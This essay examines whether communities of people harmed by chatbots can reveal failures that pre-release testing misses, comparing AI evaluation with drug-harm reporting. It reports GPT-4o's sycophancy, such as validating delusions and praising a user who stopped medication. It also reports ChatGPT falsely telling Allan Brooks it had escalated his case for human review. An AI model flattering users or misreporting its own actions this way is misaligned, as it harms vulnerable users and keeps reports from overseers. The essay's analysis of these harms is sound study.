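# Affected user communities as a source of evidence about the harms of deployed AI

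## Background: how chatbots are tested and how drug harms are reported

Some people who believe that an AI chatbot harmed them or someone close to them have formed groups that collect accounts, share stored conversations with researchers, and press companies and governments to act. These groups are affected communities, meaning people who believe that a product or disease harmed them or someone close to them, and who share and compare their accounts. Patients have formed similar groups around drugs, medical devices and poorly understood illnesses for decades. Some of those groups reached correct conclusions before experts did, and others were wrong.

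Companies test their chatbots before release. To judge whether affected communities can find failures that these tests miss, and how far to rely on their reports, readers need to know something about how the tests work and how medicine came to collect doctors' and patients' suspicions about drug harms.

### How companies build and test a chatbot

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that its developers first train to predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text. A second stage, post-training, teaches the model to answer questions and keep a consistent tone. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes this stage for ChatGPT. Staff train the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then give it prompts, score its responses, and adjust it to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several factors,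 including whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight given to each factor helps determine the chatbot's personality.

When a chatbot replies, the model uses the latest message, the conversation so far, and the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from the company. With memory, earlier conversations can also influence the reply, as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes in ChatGPT. So a person who has talked to a chatbot every night for three months is not using quite the same product as a tester who opened a new account that morning.

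Pre-release evaluation is the set of checks a company runs on a model before the public can use it. OpenAI has described the checks it used as of May 2025, and other large developers use the same broad kinds. Staff give the new model fixed sets of prompts and score the results on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Separate safety evaluations can block a launch. At OpenAI these mostly concerned malicious users trying to get dangerous help from the model, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. For its most capable models and for risky new features, the company adds red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to provoke bad behaviour. Experienced staff also spend time talking to the model, a step OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks".

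The last step is an A/B test. The company gives the new version to a small number of users, leaves the others on the old one, and compares how often each group clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which answers people prefer, and how they use the product.

Only the A/B test involves ordinary people using the chatbot for their own purposes. Even a small share of ChatGPT's users probably outnumbers the patients in most drug trials, but the test doesn't measure harm. Nobody asks the user's family how the user is doing, and a person who enjoys hearing that a bad idea is brilliant will click thumbs-up. In April 2025 OpenAI let good A/B test scores outweigh the unease of some expert testers and released an update to its GPT-4o model. It withdrew the update within days for flattering and validating users. The company then promised tests for that behaviour, an optional trial phase with volunteers, and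 a rule that such behaviour could stop a launch.

### Why medicine is the comparison

Drug regulators have long acknowledged that testing before approval cannot find every harm. *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), a guideline the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted together with European and Japanese regulators, covers drugs that people take for long periods for conditions that do not threaten life. A company will normally have given such a drug to about 1,500 people before approval. Between 300 and 600 of them should take it for six months, and 100 for a year. The regulators did not expect testing on this scale to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients.

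According to the guideline, if none of the 100 patients who take the drug for a year suffers a serious harm, that gives reasonable assurance that the true yearly rate is no higher than 3%. If the rate were exactly 3%, each patient would have a 97% chance of avoiding serious harm, and the chance that all 100 avoided it would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. Seeing no serious harms among 100 patients therefore makes any rate above 3% implausible, but a rate of 1% or 2% is still quite possible.

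If a drug causes a particular harm in 1 user in 10,000, the chance of seeing even one case among 1,500 trial patients is about 14%, and a single case would look like coincidence. If a million patients took the drug after approval, there would be about 100 cases.

Trials are also selective. *Exclusion rates in randomized controlled trials of treatments for physical conditions* (He, Morales and Guthrie, 2020) reviewed studies that applied the entry rules of 305 trials to real groups of patients with the relevant condition. The median trial would have excluded 77.1% of them. For asthma the median was 96%. The usual grounds were age, other illnesses and other medicines, which apply to many people who later take the drug. The comparisons that He and colleagues judged least open to bias gave a lower average exclusion rate, 59.9%. Their review left out trials in mental health, the field closest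 to many complaints about chatbots.

Joseph Ross of Yale and colleagues checked all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 for later safety events, meaning a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) or a public safety notice. According to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017), 32% of the products had at least one such event, and the first came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Only 3 of the 123 events were withdrawals, so most late discoveries changed what doctors and patients knew about a drug but left it on sale. The FDA safety evaluator Tiffany Kim, in *FDA's Role in Postmarketing Drug Safety Surveillance*, cites the same 32% to explain why the agency has a drug-monitoring division.

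### Spontaneous reports

A spontaneous report is an account of suspected harm that someone chooses to send in, outside any planned study. Doctors were making such reports in the nineteenth century. After a girl named Hannah Greener died under chloroform in 1848 and other deaths followed, *The Lancet* set up a commission that urged doctors in Britain and its colonies to report deaths under anaesthesia. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* (Fornasier, Francescon and colleagues, 2018) traces modern, organised reporting to thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness.

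In 1961 the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote to *The Lancet* that about 1.5% of babies are born with abnormalities, but that the figure was as high as 20% among babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide in pregnancy. In Germany, Widukind Lenz raised the same suspicion at about the same time. By then the drug had reached more than 50 countries. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* estimates that it harmed some 12,000 infants, of whom about 40% died. As an obstetrician, McBride delivered healthy babies as well as injured ones, which gave him a basis for comparison that most later reports lack.

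Britain set up the Yellow Card scheme for reporting suspected drug harms in 1964, and in 1968 ten countries joined an international monitoring programme under the World Health Organization. *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme* (Metters et al., 2004) lists the scheme's original principles. Reporting was voluntary and confidential. Doctors were to report without delay and did not have to establish that the drug was the cause. Nobody would use the reports to discipline them. The aim was to make it easy for doctors to report a suspicion and to leave specialists to assess it.

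At first the Yellow Card scheme took reports only from doctors and dentists. It later accepted them from coroners, pharmacists and nurses, but still not from patients. Metters and colleagues recommended letting patients report because they may notice things that otherwise go unreported, and because their experience had been crucial in some circumstances. The scheme began accepting patient reports in 2005, 41 years after it started (Alison Cave, *The value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated*). It now handles around 60,000 reports in an average year.

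The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the scheme today. MHRA's *The Yellow Card scheme* invites reports on medicines, vaccines, herbal remedies, medical devices and e-cigarettes, and people can still report a harm they only suspect. MHRA's *About the Yellow Card scheme* includes software, apps and artificial intelligence among medical devices. But the scheme covers healthcare products, and companies do not generally sell all-purpose chatbots as healthcare products.

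The United States has kept separate databases for drugs and devices. The drug database, FAERS, held more than 21 million reports by the end of 2020. Patients, relatives, lawyers and clinicians can report directly to the FDA on a form that covers the patient, the product, the event and the person reporting. But according to Kim, about 95% of reports reach the agency through manufacturers, which normally have to forward what they receive. A single report may list five drugs and three reactions, and openFDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* warns that nothing in the record links any one drug to any one reaction.

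Reports about medical devices go into a database called MAUDE. According to openFDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, while patients and clinicians may report voluntarily. Each record can include a code for what went wrong with the device, a code for what happened to the patient, a description in plain words, and whether the manufacturer examined the device afterwards.

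In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System to replace seven databases that together took in about 6 million reports a year. The system included drug reports at launch, and the FDA planned to add device reports by the end of May. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), notes that the launch did not change the requirements for submitting reports.

These collections can produce a signal, which is information that suggests a new link between a product and a harm and justifies a closer look. They cannot show how common the harm is because, as Metters and colleagues explain, some reports are mistaken, an unknown number of real reactions go unreported, and nobody knows exactly how many people took the medicine. Without that last number, the denominator, researchers cannot calculate a rate from the reports. FDA's *Understanding CDER's Postmarket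 Safety Surveillance Programs and Public Data* describes how the agency partly fills this gap with Sentinel, which draws on insurance claims and health records covering more than 300 million people.

### From drugs to chatbots

The comparison with drugs has limits. A pill's formula stays the same, but a company can change a chatbot without notice. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and chose not to announce the April 2025 one in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Chatbot users also don't go through a prescriber, so nobody is in McBride's position of seeing many users and being able to compare them. However, the whole conversation with a chatbot is recorded word for word, and no patient can offer such a complete record of their experience with a drug.

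With that in place, the case for listening to affected communities comes down to four premises:

1. Some serious failures appear only in conditions that pre-release tests do not reproduce.
2. The people harmed, and those close to them, notice these failures.
3. Investigators can tell their accounts apart from coincidence, error and interest.
4. Someone able to change the product can use what the accounts show.

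If all four conditions hold for the same failure, affected communities can supply evidence that a company could not have got from its tests alone. Meeting only some of them is not enough, since nobody will report a harm that tests miss if nobody notices it. The accounts do not all have to be true. The Yellow Card scheme has always accepted mistaken reports in order to get early ones.

The record since thalidomide makes it hard to deny that serious drug harms escape testing. The same claim about chatbots needs its own evidence, because their harms would escape for different reasons. A drug trial of 1,500 people misses a rare reaction because it is too small, while a chatbot company with millions of users is more likely to miss a harm because it measured the wrong thing or stopped measuring too soon.

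Harm can be hard to notice. The injuries that led doctors to raise the alarm about thalidomide were visible at birth, but someone who comes to hold a false belief during long conversations with a chatbot does not experience it as false, and may think only the chatbot understands them. A husband or sister may notice the change first, without having seen the conversations.

The argument is probably weakest on how to tell which reported harms a chatbot caused. Thalidomide caused a limb malformation so rare that a cluster of cases stood out, but delusions, despair and broken marriages were all common before chatbots existed. Kim lists the worsening of an existing illness among the things that the FDA's drug reports handle badly, and many complaints about chatbots are of this kind. Media attention and lawsuits also affect how many people report, and chatbots have had plenty of both.

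Acting on a good report should be easier with chatbots than with drugs, because a company can change a chatbot for all its users within days. But its engineers need to know which version was running and what came before the bad reply. After an incident with a medical device, the MHRA tells people not to throw the device away or repair it. A chatbot user can save the conversation but not the model, which the company may have replaced by the time anyone reads the complaint.

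## What counts as an affected community

A group can be an affected community even if its members are wrong about the harm. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a group qualified until an investigation was over, and the record would leave out groups that turned out to be wrong.

Comparing accounts matters as much as believing in the harm. Someone who sends in a Yellow Card alone is a single complainant, and specialists look for patterns across the cards. Members of an affected community find some of those patterns themselves. Dupré's *Support Group Launches for People Suffering "AI Psychosis"* described one such group in July 2025, made up of about two dozen people who had gone through a crisis during heavy chatbot use or had watched a relative go through one. When they compared unrelated cases, they kept finding the same odd words in the conversations, such as "recursion", "glyph", "flamebearer"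 and "spiral", a pattern nobody could have seen from a single transcript.

The members also noticed that many of the crises had begun or worsened in late April and early May 2025, and linked this to an expansion of ChatGPT's memory. But OpenAI released and withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update at around the same time, so either change could explain the timing.

### Auditors, advocates and fans

Ordinary users also find faults in software that has not harmed them. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos et al., 2021) named this practice and collected 15 cases. In one, a researcher posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and the site's automatic cropping tool left only the researcher in view. Other users uploaded their own pictures to see which faces the tool would keep, and built on or disputed each other's results. Twitter said it had tested the tool for bias before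 using it. The 15 cases differ in how much the users knew about algorithms, how closely they worked together, and how far they ran the investigation without outside organisers. For example, many people questioned Booking.com's hotel ratings, but the site gave them almost no way to talk to one another.

An auditor's finding about a badly cropped picture is fairly easy to check, because anyone can upload the same picture and look at the result, whereas nobody can rerun three months of conversation that ended in a divorce. But the cropped picture shows little about what happened to anyone afterwards, which is most of what an affected community knows. Some people are both auditors and affected users, such as the small-business owners who suspected that Yelp's review filter punished them for not buying advertising. They were testing the filter and also believed it was driving customers away.

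Professional advocates may not have suffered the harms they work on. The Tech Justice Law Project, a non-profit in Washington, D.C., sues chatbot companies on behalf of people who say chatbots harmed them. Its lawyers need cases that will stand up in court, so they select their clients from a wider group of people who report harm. That wider group is a better source of evidence about how a harm usually unfolds.

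Fan communities also compare their experiences, often in great detail, but they are comparing experiences of something they enjoy. They are harder to classify when a company changes or withdraws the product and fans start to describe the loss as an injury.

### The Human Line Project

The people Dupré described in July 2025 had gathered around the Human Line Project, which has since become the best-known affected community for chatbot harms. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, was a 25-year-old business coach in Trois-Rivières, Quebec. Patriquin (2025), in *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI*, describes how it began. In March 2025 one of Brisson's relatives emailed the family saying he had used ChatGPT to develop an AI that was sentient and capable of love. Within a week he had cut off everyone except Brisson. Brisson's mother called the police, who found him looking as if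 he had not eaten or slept for days and took him to a psychiatric hospital. He kept messaging the chatbot from there.

Brisson looked for research or advice and found almost none. He wrote two questionnaires and sent them to people who had posted about similar experiences, mostly on Reddit. He asked whether they had lost a job or gone into hospital, how their behaviour had changed, and whether they believed the AI was conscious. He also put an anonymous form on a website.

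Six of the first eight or ten replies described a death or a hospital stay. Patriquin reports that Brisson approached more than 100 people, while Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) quotes him as saying he wrote to about 25 in the first week. The larger number may cover a longer period. Dividing the six grave cases by either number would not give a reliable rate, because people with a catastrophe to report may be more likely to answer a stranger's questions.

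One of the people Brisson found on Reddit was Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Ontario. Brooks had spent three weeks in May 2025 convinced, with ChatGPT's constant encouragement, that he had discovered mathematics that could break the world's encryption. The two men and a few others started a group chat, which later moved to the chat platform Discord. In July it had two dozen active members, including people in Canada, the United States and Belgium. By the end of the year there were nearly 200, and the project had collected nearly 250 claims of harm, according to Dupré in *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*. An AFP report in Daily Sabah put the membership at 300 in May 2026, and a little later The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* put it at about 400, with around 20 people attending the video meetings each week. Most members had used ChatGPT,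 while others had used Gemini, Claude, Replika or Grok.

The group was easier to join at first. Some people joined while still in crisis, posted long AI-written texts about their discoveries, and argued with members who doubted them. The Hustle also mentions trolling by AI enthusiasts. Moderators now meet each applicant on a video call. New members write an introduction and read other people's, and many then realise how closely their story resembles the rest. Former users and relatives have separate channels, because a man whose wife has left him for what she takes to be spirits in ChatGPT may not want to hear from someone who still speaks reverently of his own chatbot. Both groups can meet on a general weekly call, where the moderators say each learns from the other.

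The project is therefore both a support group and a data collector, and these roles conflict. Hearing that 200 other people have the same story helps a frightened newcomer, but people who compare notes also pick up each other's words and explanations, so a researcher would rather have the newcomer's account first. An answer on the anonymous form from someone who has never met the group is better independent evidence than the same story told after six months of weekly calls. Vetting creates a similar conflict because it protects members from people who insist that their delusions are true, but also keeps most of those people's accounts out of the discussion.

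The project's total also depends partly on how hard its staff and volunteers have looked for cases. They search Reddit and other forums for stories and then send out questionnaires, so many of the reports are not spontaneous in the way a Yellow Card is.

By November 2025 Brisson and his deputy had put $65,000 of their savings into the project, which had about 15 employees and volunteers, including Brooks. It was introducing members to academics, journalists and lawyers, and Brisson wanted courts and governments to force changes on the companies. The project is therefore partly an advocacy body, but it still counts as an affected community because its leaders and members include people who went through these crises or watched a relative do so. Readers of its figures should keep in mind that the people collecting them are also campaigning.

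### Bereaved parents

Parents who have lost a child are a smaller and more public group. Megan Garcia spoke out about her son Sewell Setzer, who died by suicide at 14 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Matthew and Maria Raine did the same after the death of their son Adam, who was 16 and had confided in ChatGPT. Other families have followed. According to Longmore's *Delusion, paranoia, spiralling*, four of the seven lawsuits that two legal organisations brought against OpenAI in late 2025 involve suicides.

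A parent who goes public alone is a single complainant, but parents become a community as they meet and compare what happened. They have met largely through lawyers and hearings, much as Brisson's group did through Reddit. For instance, Garcia and Matthew Raine testified at the same US Senate hearing in September 2025.

Families whose child died after using a chatbot have clearly suffered a harm, and the child can't give an account of it. Parents are the best available witnesses to how their child slept, ate and behaved in the last months, and some also have records of the conversations. They don't know any better than anyone else what their child would have done without the chatbot, and it would be cruel and unreasonable to make their credibility depend on answering that.

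The group also leaves out some families who belong in it. Parents who never got into their child's phone may not know that a chatbot played any part.

### When the safety change is the injury

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protest under the hashtag #keep4o began within hours, and the company restored GPT-4o within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and the protest grew larger than before.

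Some of these people believed that the company had hurt them. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts that 381 accounts wrote in the first nine days. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One user mourned a "digital friend", and another wrote that losing the model without notice was a huge blow to a creative business. A Japanese commenter quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) said they had cried all morning.

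Others just liked the old model better. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, up to the end of March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement (a post could give two reasons). Missing a writing style is a complaint about a product, and calling it harm would stretch the word. So #keep4o included an affected community, but fans and annoyed customers also used the hashtag, and a count of posts doesn't separate these groups.

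OpenAI regarded some of what these users missed as dangerous. It listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. In September 2025 it began switching sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Users complained about such interventions in thousands of posts.

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the common charge that the newer models had lost empathy. They wrote 14 emotionally difficult ten-turn conversations, ran each five times on GPT-4o and two newer OpenAI models, and had an automated judge score the 2,100 replies out of 10. Average empathy barely differed, at 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. Crisis detection improved from 8.41 to 9.20, while avoidance of harmful or overreaching advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. The gap was widest in a conversation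 with a minor who disclosed self-harm, where GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis detection in the early turns and GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in caution for a loss of empathy. They may be right, but their test is a weak guide to what #keep4o users lost. It included nobody who had used the model for a year, and it tested GPT-5-mini rather than the full GPT-5. Every model also averaged close to 9 for empathy, which left the judge little room to record a difference that a person might feel at once. The scores do show why a user's distress and their diagnosis should be treated separately. Someone who writes that they have been grieving since Thursday is the best authority on their grief, but they have no special knowledge of whether GPT-4o was good for them or how it would have answered a suicidal teenager.

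Some #keep4o users may have been in trouble without knowing it. Daily Sabah describes a former prison officer, Millar, who believed he had solved fusion energy. He disliked the less flattering chatbot that arrived in August 2025, found a way to go back to the old model, and carried on. His complaint would then have looked like any other #keep4o post. By May 2026 he was a member of the Human Line Project and said the chatbot had basically ruined his life. His case proves nothing about the thousands of other users, most of whom may have been well, but it is a reason not to treat wanting a model back as evidence that the model was harmless.

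Users of Replika, an AI companion app, staged a similar revolt in 2023 after its makers removed erotic role-play. According to research that Lai summarises, users experienced the change as the death of their companion and felt betrayed by the company. Their grief isn't surprising, since Keeman and Keeman cite a survey in which about 37% of Replika users called their companion a partner. Users who compared these experiences with one another were clearly an affected community. But Keeman and Keeman also cite a 2025 study which found that companion chatbots on several platforms continued with sexual content after users had refused it. People who had been through that might well have welcomed the removal of erotic role-play.

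Users who report harm from a model and users who report harm from its sudden removal can both be right about what happened to them. Similarly, a drug can injure some patients while its sudden withdrawal harms others, and regulators don't have to choose which group to believe. Lai suggests that companies offer archives, optional access to old models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. Companies could use these measures to address the harm of sudden removal without accepting the claim that nothing was wrong with the original model.

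### People who say they were not harmed

AI researcher Adele Lopez gave the name spiralism to a pattern she found in thousands of chatbot conversations. Users described contact with "the Spiral", a mystical force linked to consciousness and hidden physics, and felt a duty to tell others about it. Some tried to found communities, but many of their accounts drew little or no response, according to *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026), a blog post based on reporting by *The Verge*.

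Spiralists are not an affected community, even if their posts worry outsiders, because they don't believe that the chatbot has harmed them. Some may believe that a company is harming the chatbot, and a person who considers the chatbot a friend could say that the company has hurt someone close to them, but the definition concerns harm to people. An unusual faith is also not an injury in itself, which is why Brooks finds spiritual delusions the hardest to argue with: "How can you tell someone that they're wrong?"

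Investigators can still learn from what spiralists write if they read it as a possible symptom rather than a complaint. A developer in the early support group searched the web for words a friend's wife had used during her crisis and found hundreds of pages by strangers who appeared to be in the same state.

A person can also move quickly from one category to another. James, a man in upstate New York, had spent $900 on a computer to free ChatGPT from OpenAI when he read a newspaper article about Brooks and, a few paragraphs in, recognised himself. His conversations with ChatGPT had not changed, but before reading the article he would have denied that anything was wrong. He is now a moderator of the support group. Brooks says he gets as many emails from people who insist they were never deluded as from people who recognised themselves as James did. If an affected community includes only people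 who believe they were harmed, it will therefore leave out many of those in the deepest trouble, unless a relative speaks for them.

That puts a lot of weight on relatives. Dex, the pseudonym of one of the group's founders, joined after his wife began communicating with what she believed were spiritual entities in ChatGPT. The couple, who have two young children, are divorcing. Dex belongs to the affected community in his own right because he has lost his marriage. It is harder to say whether he can also report a harm to his wife. She may be ill and unable to see it, or she may have adopted a religion he finds absurd and left a marriage she no longer wanted. He is not a neutral judge of which is true, because he is divorcing her.

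It helps to separate a relative's observations from their conclusions. Dex can report that his wife began to behave erratically and to write in what seemed like a foreign language. Other people can confirm a lost job, an empty bank account or a week without sleep, which would be signs of trouble whatever she believed. Brisson's questionnaire covers several such signs. It also includes a question about whether the person thinks the AI is conscious. The answer is useful for recognising the pattern, but that belief should not count as an injury. The record should include the wife's denial alongside Dex's account. If the only evidence of harm is that she believes something he doesn't, her word should prevail.

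Sometimes the user later agrees with the relative, which makes the account much stronger. Brisson's relative left hospital in April 2025. According to Brisson, he now accepts that the chatbot caused his psychosis and is proud that his story inspired the project. He still uses ChatGPT occasionally, and Brisson thinks part of him wishes it had all been real.

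## Failures that tests before release miss

A company can miss a failure before release because nobody tested for it. Staff may also test for it and find nothing, because it appears only after months of use, when the model's memory holds many old conversations, or when the user is already close to a breakdown. Some damage also happens outside the chat, in a marriage or at work, where tests of the model's answers won't detect it.

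This difference matters for the premise that some serious failures appear only in conditions that pre-release tests do not reproduce. A company that forgot to test for something can add the test and won't need outside help next time. But if no test can reproduce the conditions, or the damage falls outside the chat, the company will depend on users and families to report the harm for as long as it sells the product. All of these gaps played a part in the sycophancy of GPT-4o, the best-documented chatbot failure so far. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of the facts.

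### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of ChatGPT users. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". People tend to approve of replies that agree with them, so rewarding approval made the model more agreeable. Memory seemed to make the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

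OpenAI's fixed sets of test prompts gave good results, and so did the A/B test, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Users in the A/B test preferred the answers of the winning version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day. Daily return had become an important measure of success at the company, but a person who was becoming delusional and talked to ChatGPT every night would also have raised it.

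According to OpenAI, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some of them worried more about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Employees told the *Times* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language, and that the team opened a channel on the company's internal chat system to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if that discussion never became a formal finding, but "slightly off" would then understate what the team thought. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, so those with doubts had no measurements of it to weigh against the A/B results.

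OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained right away. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Four former US government technology officials collected worse examples in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). When a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT said it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". Another user reported that after an hour the model insisted that the user was a divine messenger.

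Many of the people who posted such examples were probably unharmed. They were auditing the chatbot, much as Twitter users had audited the cropping tool, and some of the failures took only one message to produce. By Sunday OpenAI had enough evidence to act. It changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The previous version, known inside the company as GG, dated from late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. OpenAI did not go back further because that would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Public complaints had led the company to withdraw a version whose flattery was obvious in a screenshot, but the chatbot was still sycophantic.

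### Allan Brooks's three weeks

Brooks's crisis came in May, after the rollback, so he was probably talking to GG. He was 47 and had no history of mental illness. According to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, he spent 300 hours over 21 days talking to ChatGPT. The log is more than a million words long.

Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities before leaving the company, analysed the log with Brooks's permission. Adler (2025) describes in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* how ChatGPT built up Brooks's belief that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet. It treated signals from his future self as evidence that he could not die, encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to contact the US National Security Agency.

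Adler then ran some of OpenAI's safety classifiers, programs that label text for a particular trait, on parts of the log. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had developed the classifiers and released them in March 2025, two months before Brooks's crisis. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports that in one sample of 200 messages, the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming the user's uniqueness. The sample is a small part of a very long log, and the percentages would mean less if the classifiers also flagged most ordinary conversations with GPT-4o. Still, OpenAI had a tool that could have drawn attention to this conversation while it was going on.

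It is unclear whether OpenAI was running the classifiers on live conversations. Adler told Nolan that the classifiers' signal "was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop" (*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, 2025). At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress.

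Brooks escaped with the help of a different chatbot, Google's Gemini. He then told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know what had happened. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now", and a few hours later that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that the conversation was awaiting human review. These claims were false, as ChatGPT could not request a human review and had no access to any automatic flags on the conversation. Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found the claims so insistent that he asked the company whether it had given ChatGPT this ability.

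Brooks was suspicious and wrote to OpenAI's support staff himself, offering the full transcripts. They sent him instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered about him. He wrote back that this was "a serious report of psychological harm". They replied that chatbots make things up and suggested clicking thumbs-down on bad replies. He tried a third time with files of excerpts and got no further.

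A more trusting user would have accepted ChatGPT's assurance, and OpenAI would have received no report. Adler mentions another man, who believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives and who died in a confrontation with police that April. Nobody can count the complaints lost this way. A tester could check for the problem by asking the chatbot whether it can report itself, but the tester would have to think of the question, and the chatbot might well answer correctly in a new conversation.

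### Harms that build up over many conversations

Most safety tests give a model a prompt written by a researcher and judge its single answer. In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests cannot capture harms that develop through repeated use. They imagine a college student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Every reply would pass a standard safety test, but the student's decisions and emotional life gradually come to depend on the companion.

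Ibrahim and colleagues argue that some problems develop over time. A slight bias repeated across many conversations can shape how a manager hires. Warm replies that are harmless once can lead to dependence if they come every night. Some behaviour, such as a chatbot expressing humanlike desires, may appear only after several turns. They also object that standard tests assume one universal user, though people differ in knowledge and state of mind, and models adapt to them. Finally, testing a model's text cannot establish how it affects a reader. For example, a classifier can label a reply as manipulative without showing that it changed anyone's decision.

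The college student is invented, and the paper is an argument rather than an experiment. But OpenAI conceded part of its argument in August 2025, after the parents of Adam Raine sued, by acknowledging that the company's safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. The point about a universal user also has some support. Mental health professionals told the *Times* that people prone to delusional thinking, perhaps 5% to 15% of the population, were the most vulnerable to constant validation. An average score across all users could easily hide what happens to this group.

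Brooks's log only partly fits the argument, because individual replies in it were not harmless. The classifiers flagged most of the messages in Adler's sample, and a single page might well have alarmed a human reviewer. But the conversation that led to that page would have been hard to produce before release. A tester would have had to write at enormous length as a man who was slowly being persuaded, and repeat this for each of OpenAI's five major updates in a year. Researchers have since used chatbots to simulate such users, as MIT Media Lab describes, and OpenAI has tested newer models on real past conversations.

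Studies can also measure how a chatbot affects people, but one with about a thousand participants is a poor way to find rare but severe harms. In autumn 2024, researchers at OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and asked 981 recruits to use it daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes, though unhappy people may also turn to a chatbot more. But if 1 user in 10,000 lost touch with reality in a given month, the chance of seeing even one case among the 981 recruits would be about 9%.

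Ibrahim and colleagues want companies to design realistic scenarios, measure changes in people's beliefs, moods and actions, and combine live studies with chat logs and simulated users. They also recognise the ethical difficulty of studying how a harm develops without inflicting it on participants.

Even a perfect simulation of a chat would miss much of the harm, because a chat log records a missed meal or a lost job only if the user mentions it. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Anthony Tan, a 26-year-old software developer in Toronto who came to believe he was living in a simulation. He stopped eating, began to doubt that the people around him were real, and spent three weeks in a psychiatric ward. Researchers at Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, studied delusional spirals, which are long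 exchanges in which a user's false beliefs and the chatbot's replies reinforce each other. The institute describes ruined relationships and careers among the people whose spirals were studied, and one suicide.

### Could OpenAI have tested for it?

OpenAI knew about sycophancy before April 2025. A researcher had warned of "sycophant models" in 2021, Anthropic had built a test for the problem in 2022, and Georgetown Law points to two public collections of test questions. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibited sycophancy. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at the company, asked one of its models about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and some of the answers contained disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the *Times* that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". If she is right, the reports of 2025 are evidence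 that OpenAI neglected an obvious test, rather than that testing has limits.

The charge of neglect is hard to answer for the April update, because HH failed in short exchanges that any tester could have typed. Techzine (2025) reported that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models a few months later, they found that Claude, too, was regularly sycophantic and sometimes confirmed delusions. A researcher who had tested several companies' chatbots was more forgiving and told 404 Media that the labs probably didn't anticipate these harms, though there was also pressure to release models quickly. This lack of foresight is hard to reconcile with Krueger's experience at OpenAI, even if nobody there foresaw three-week delusions about mathematics.

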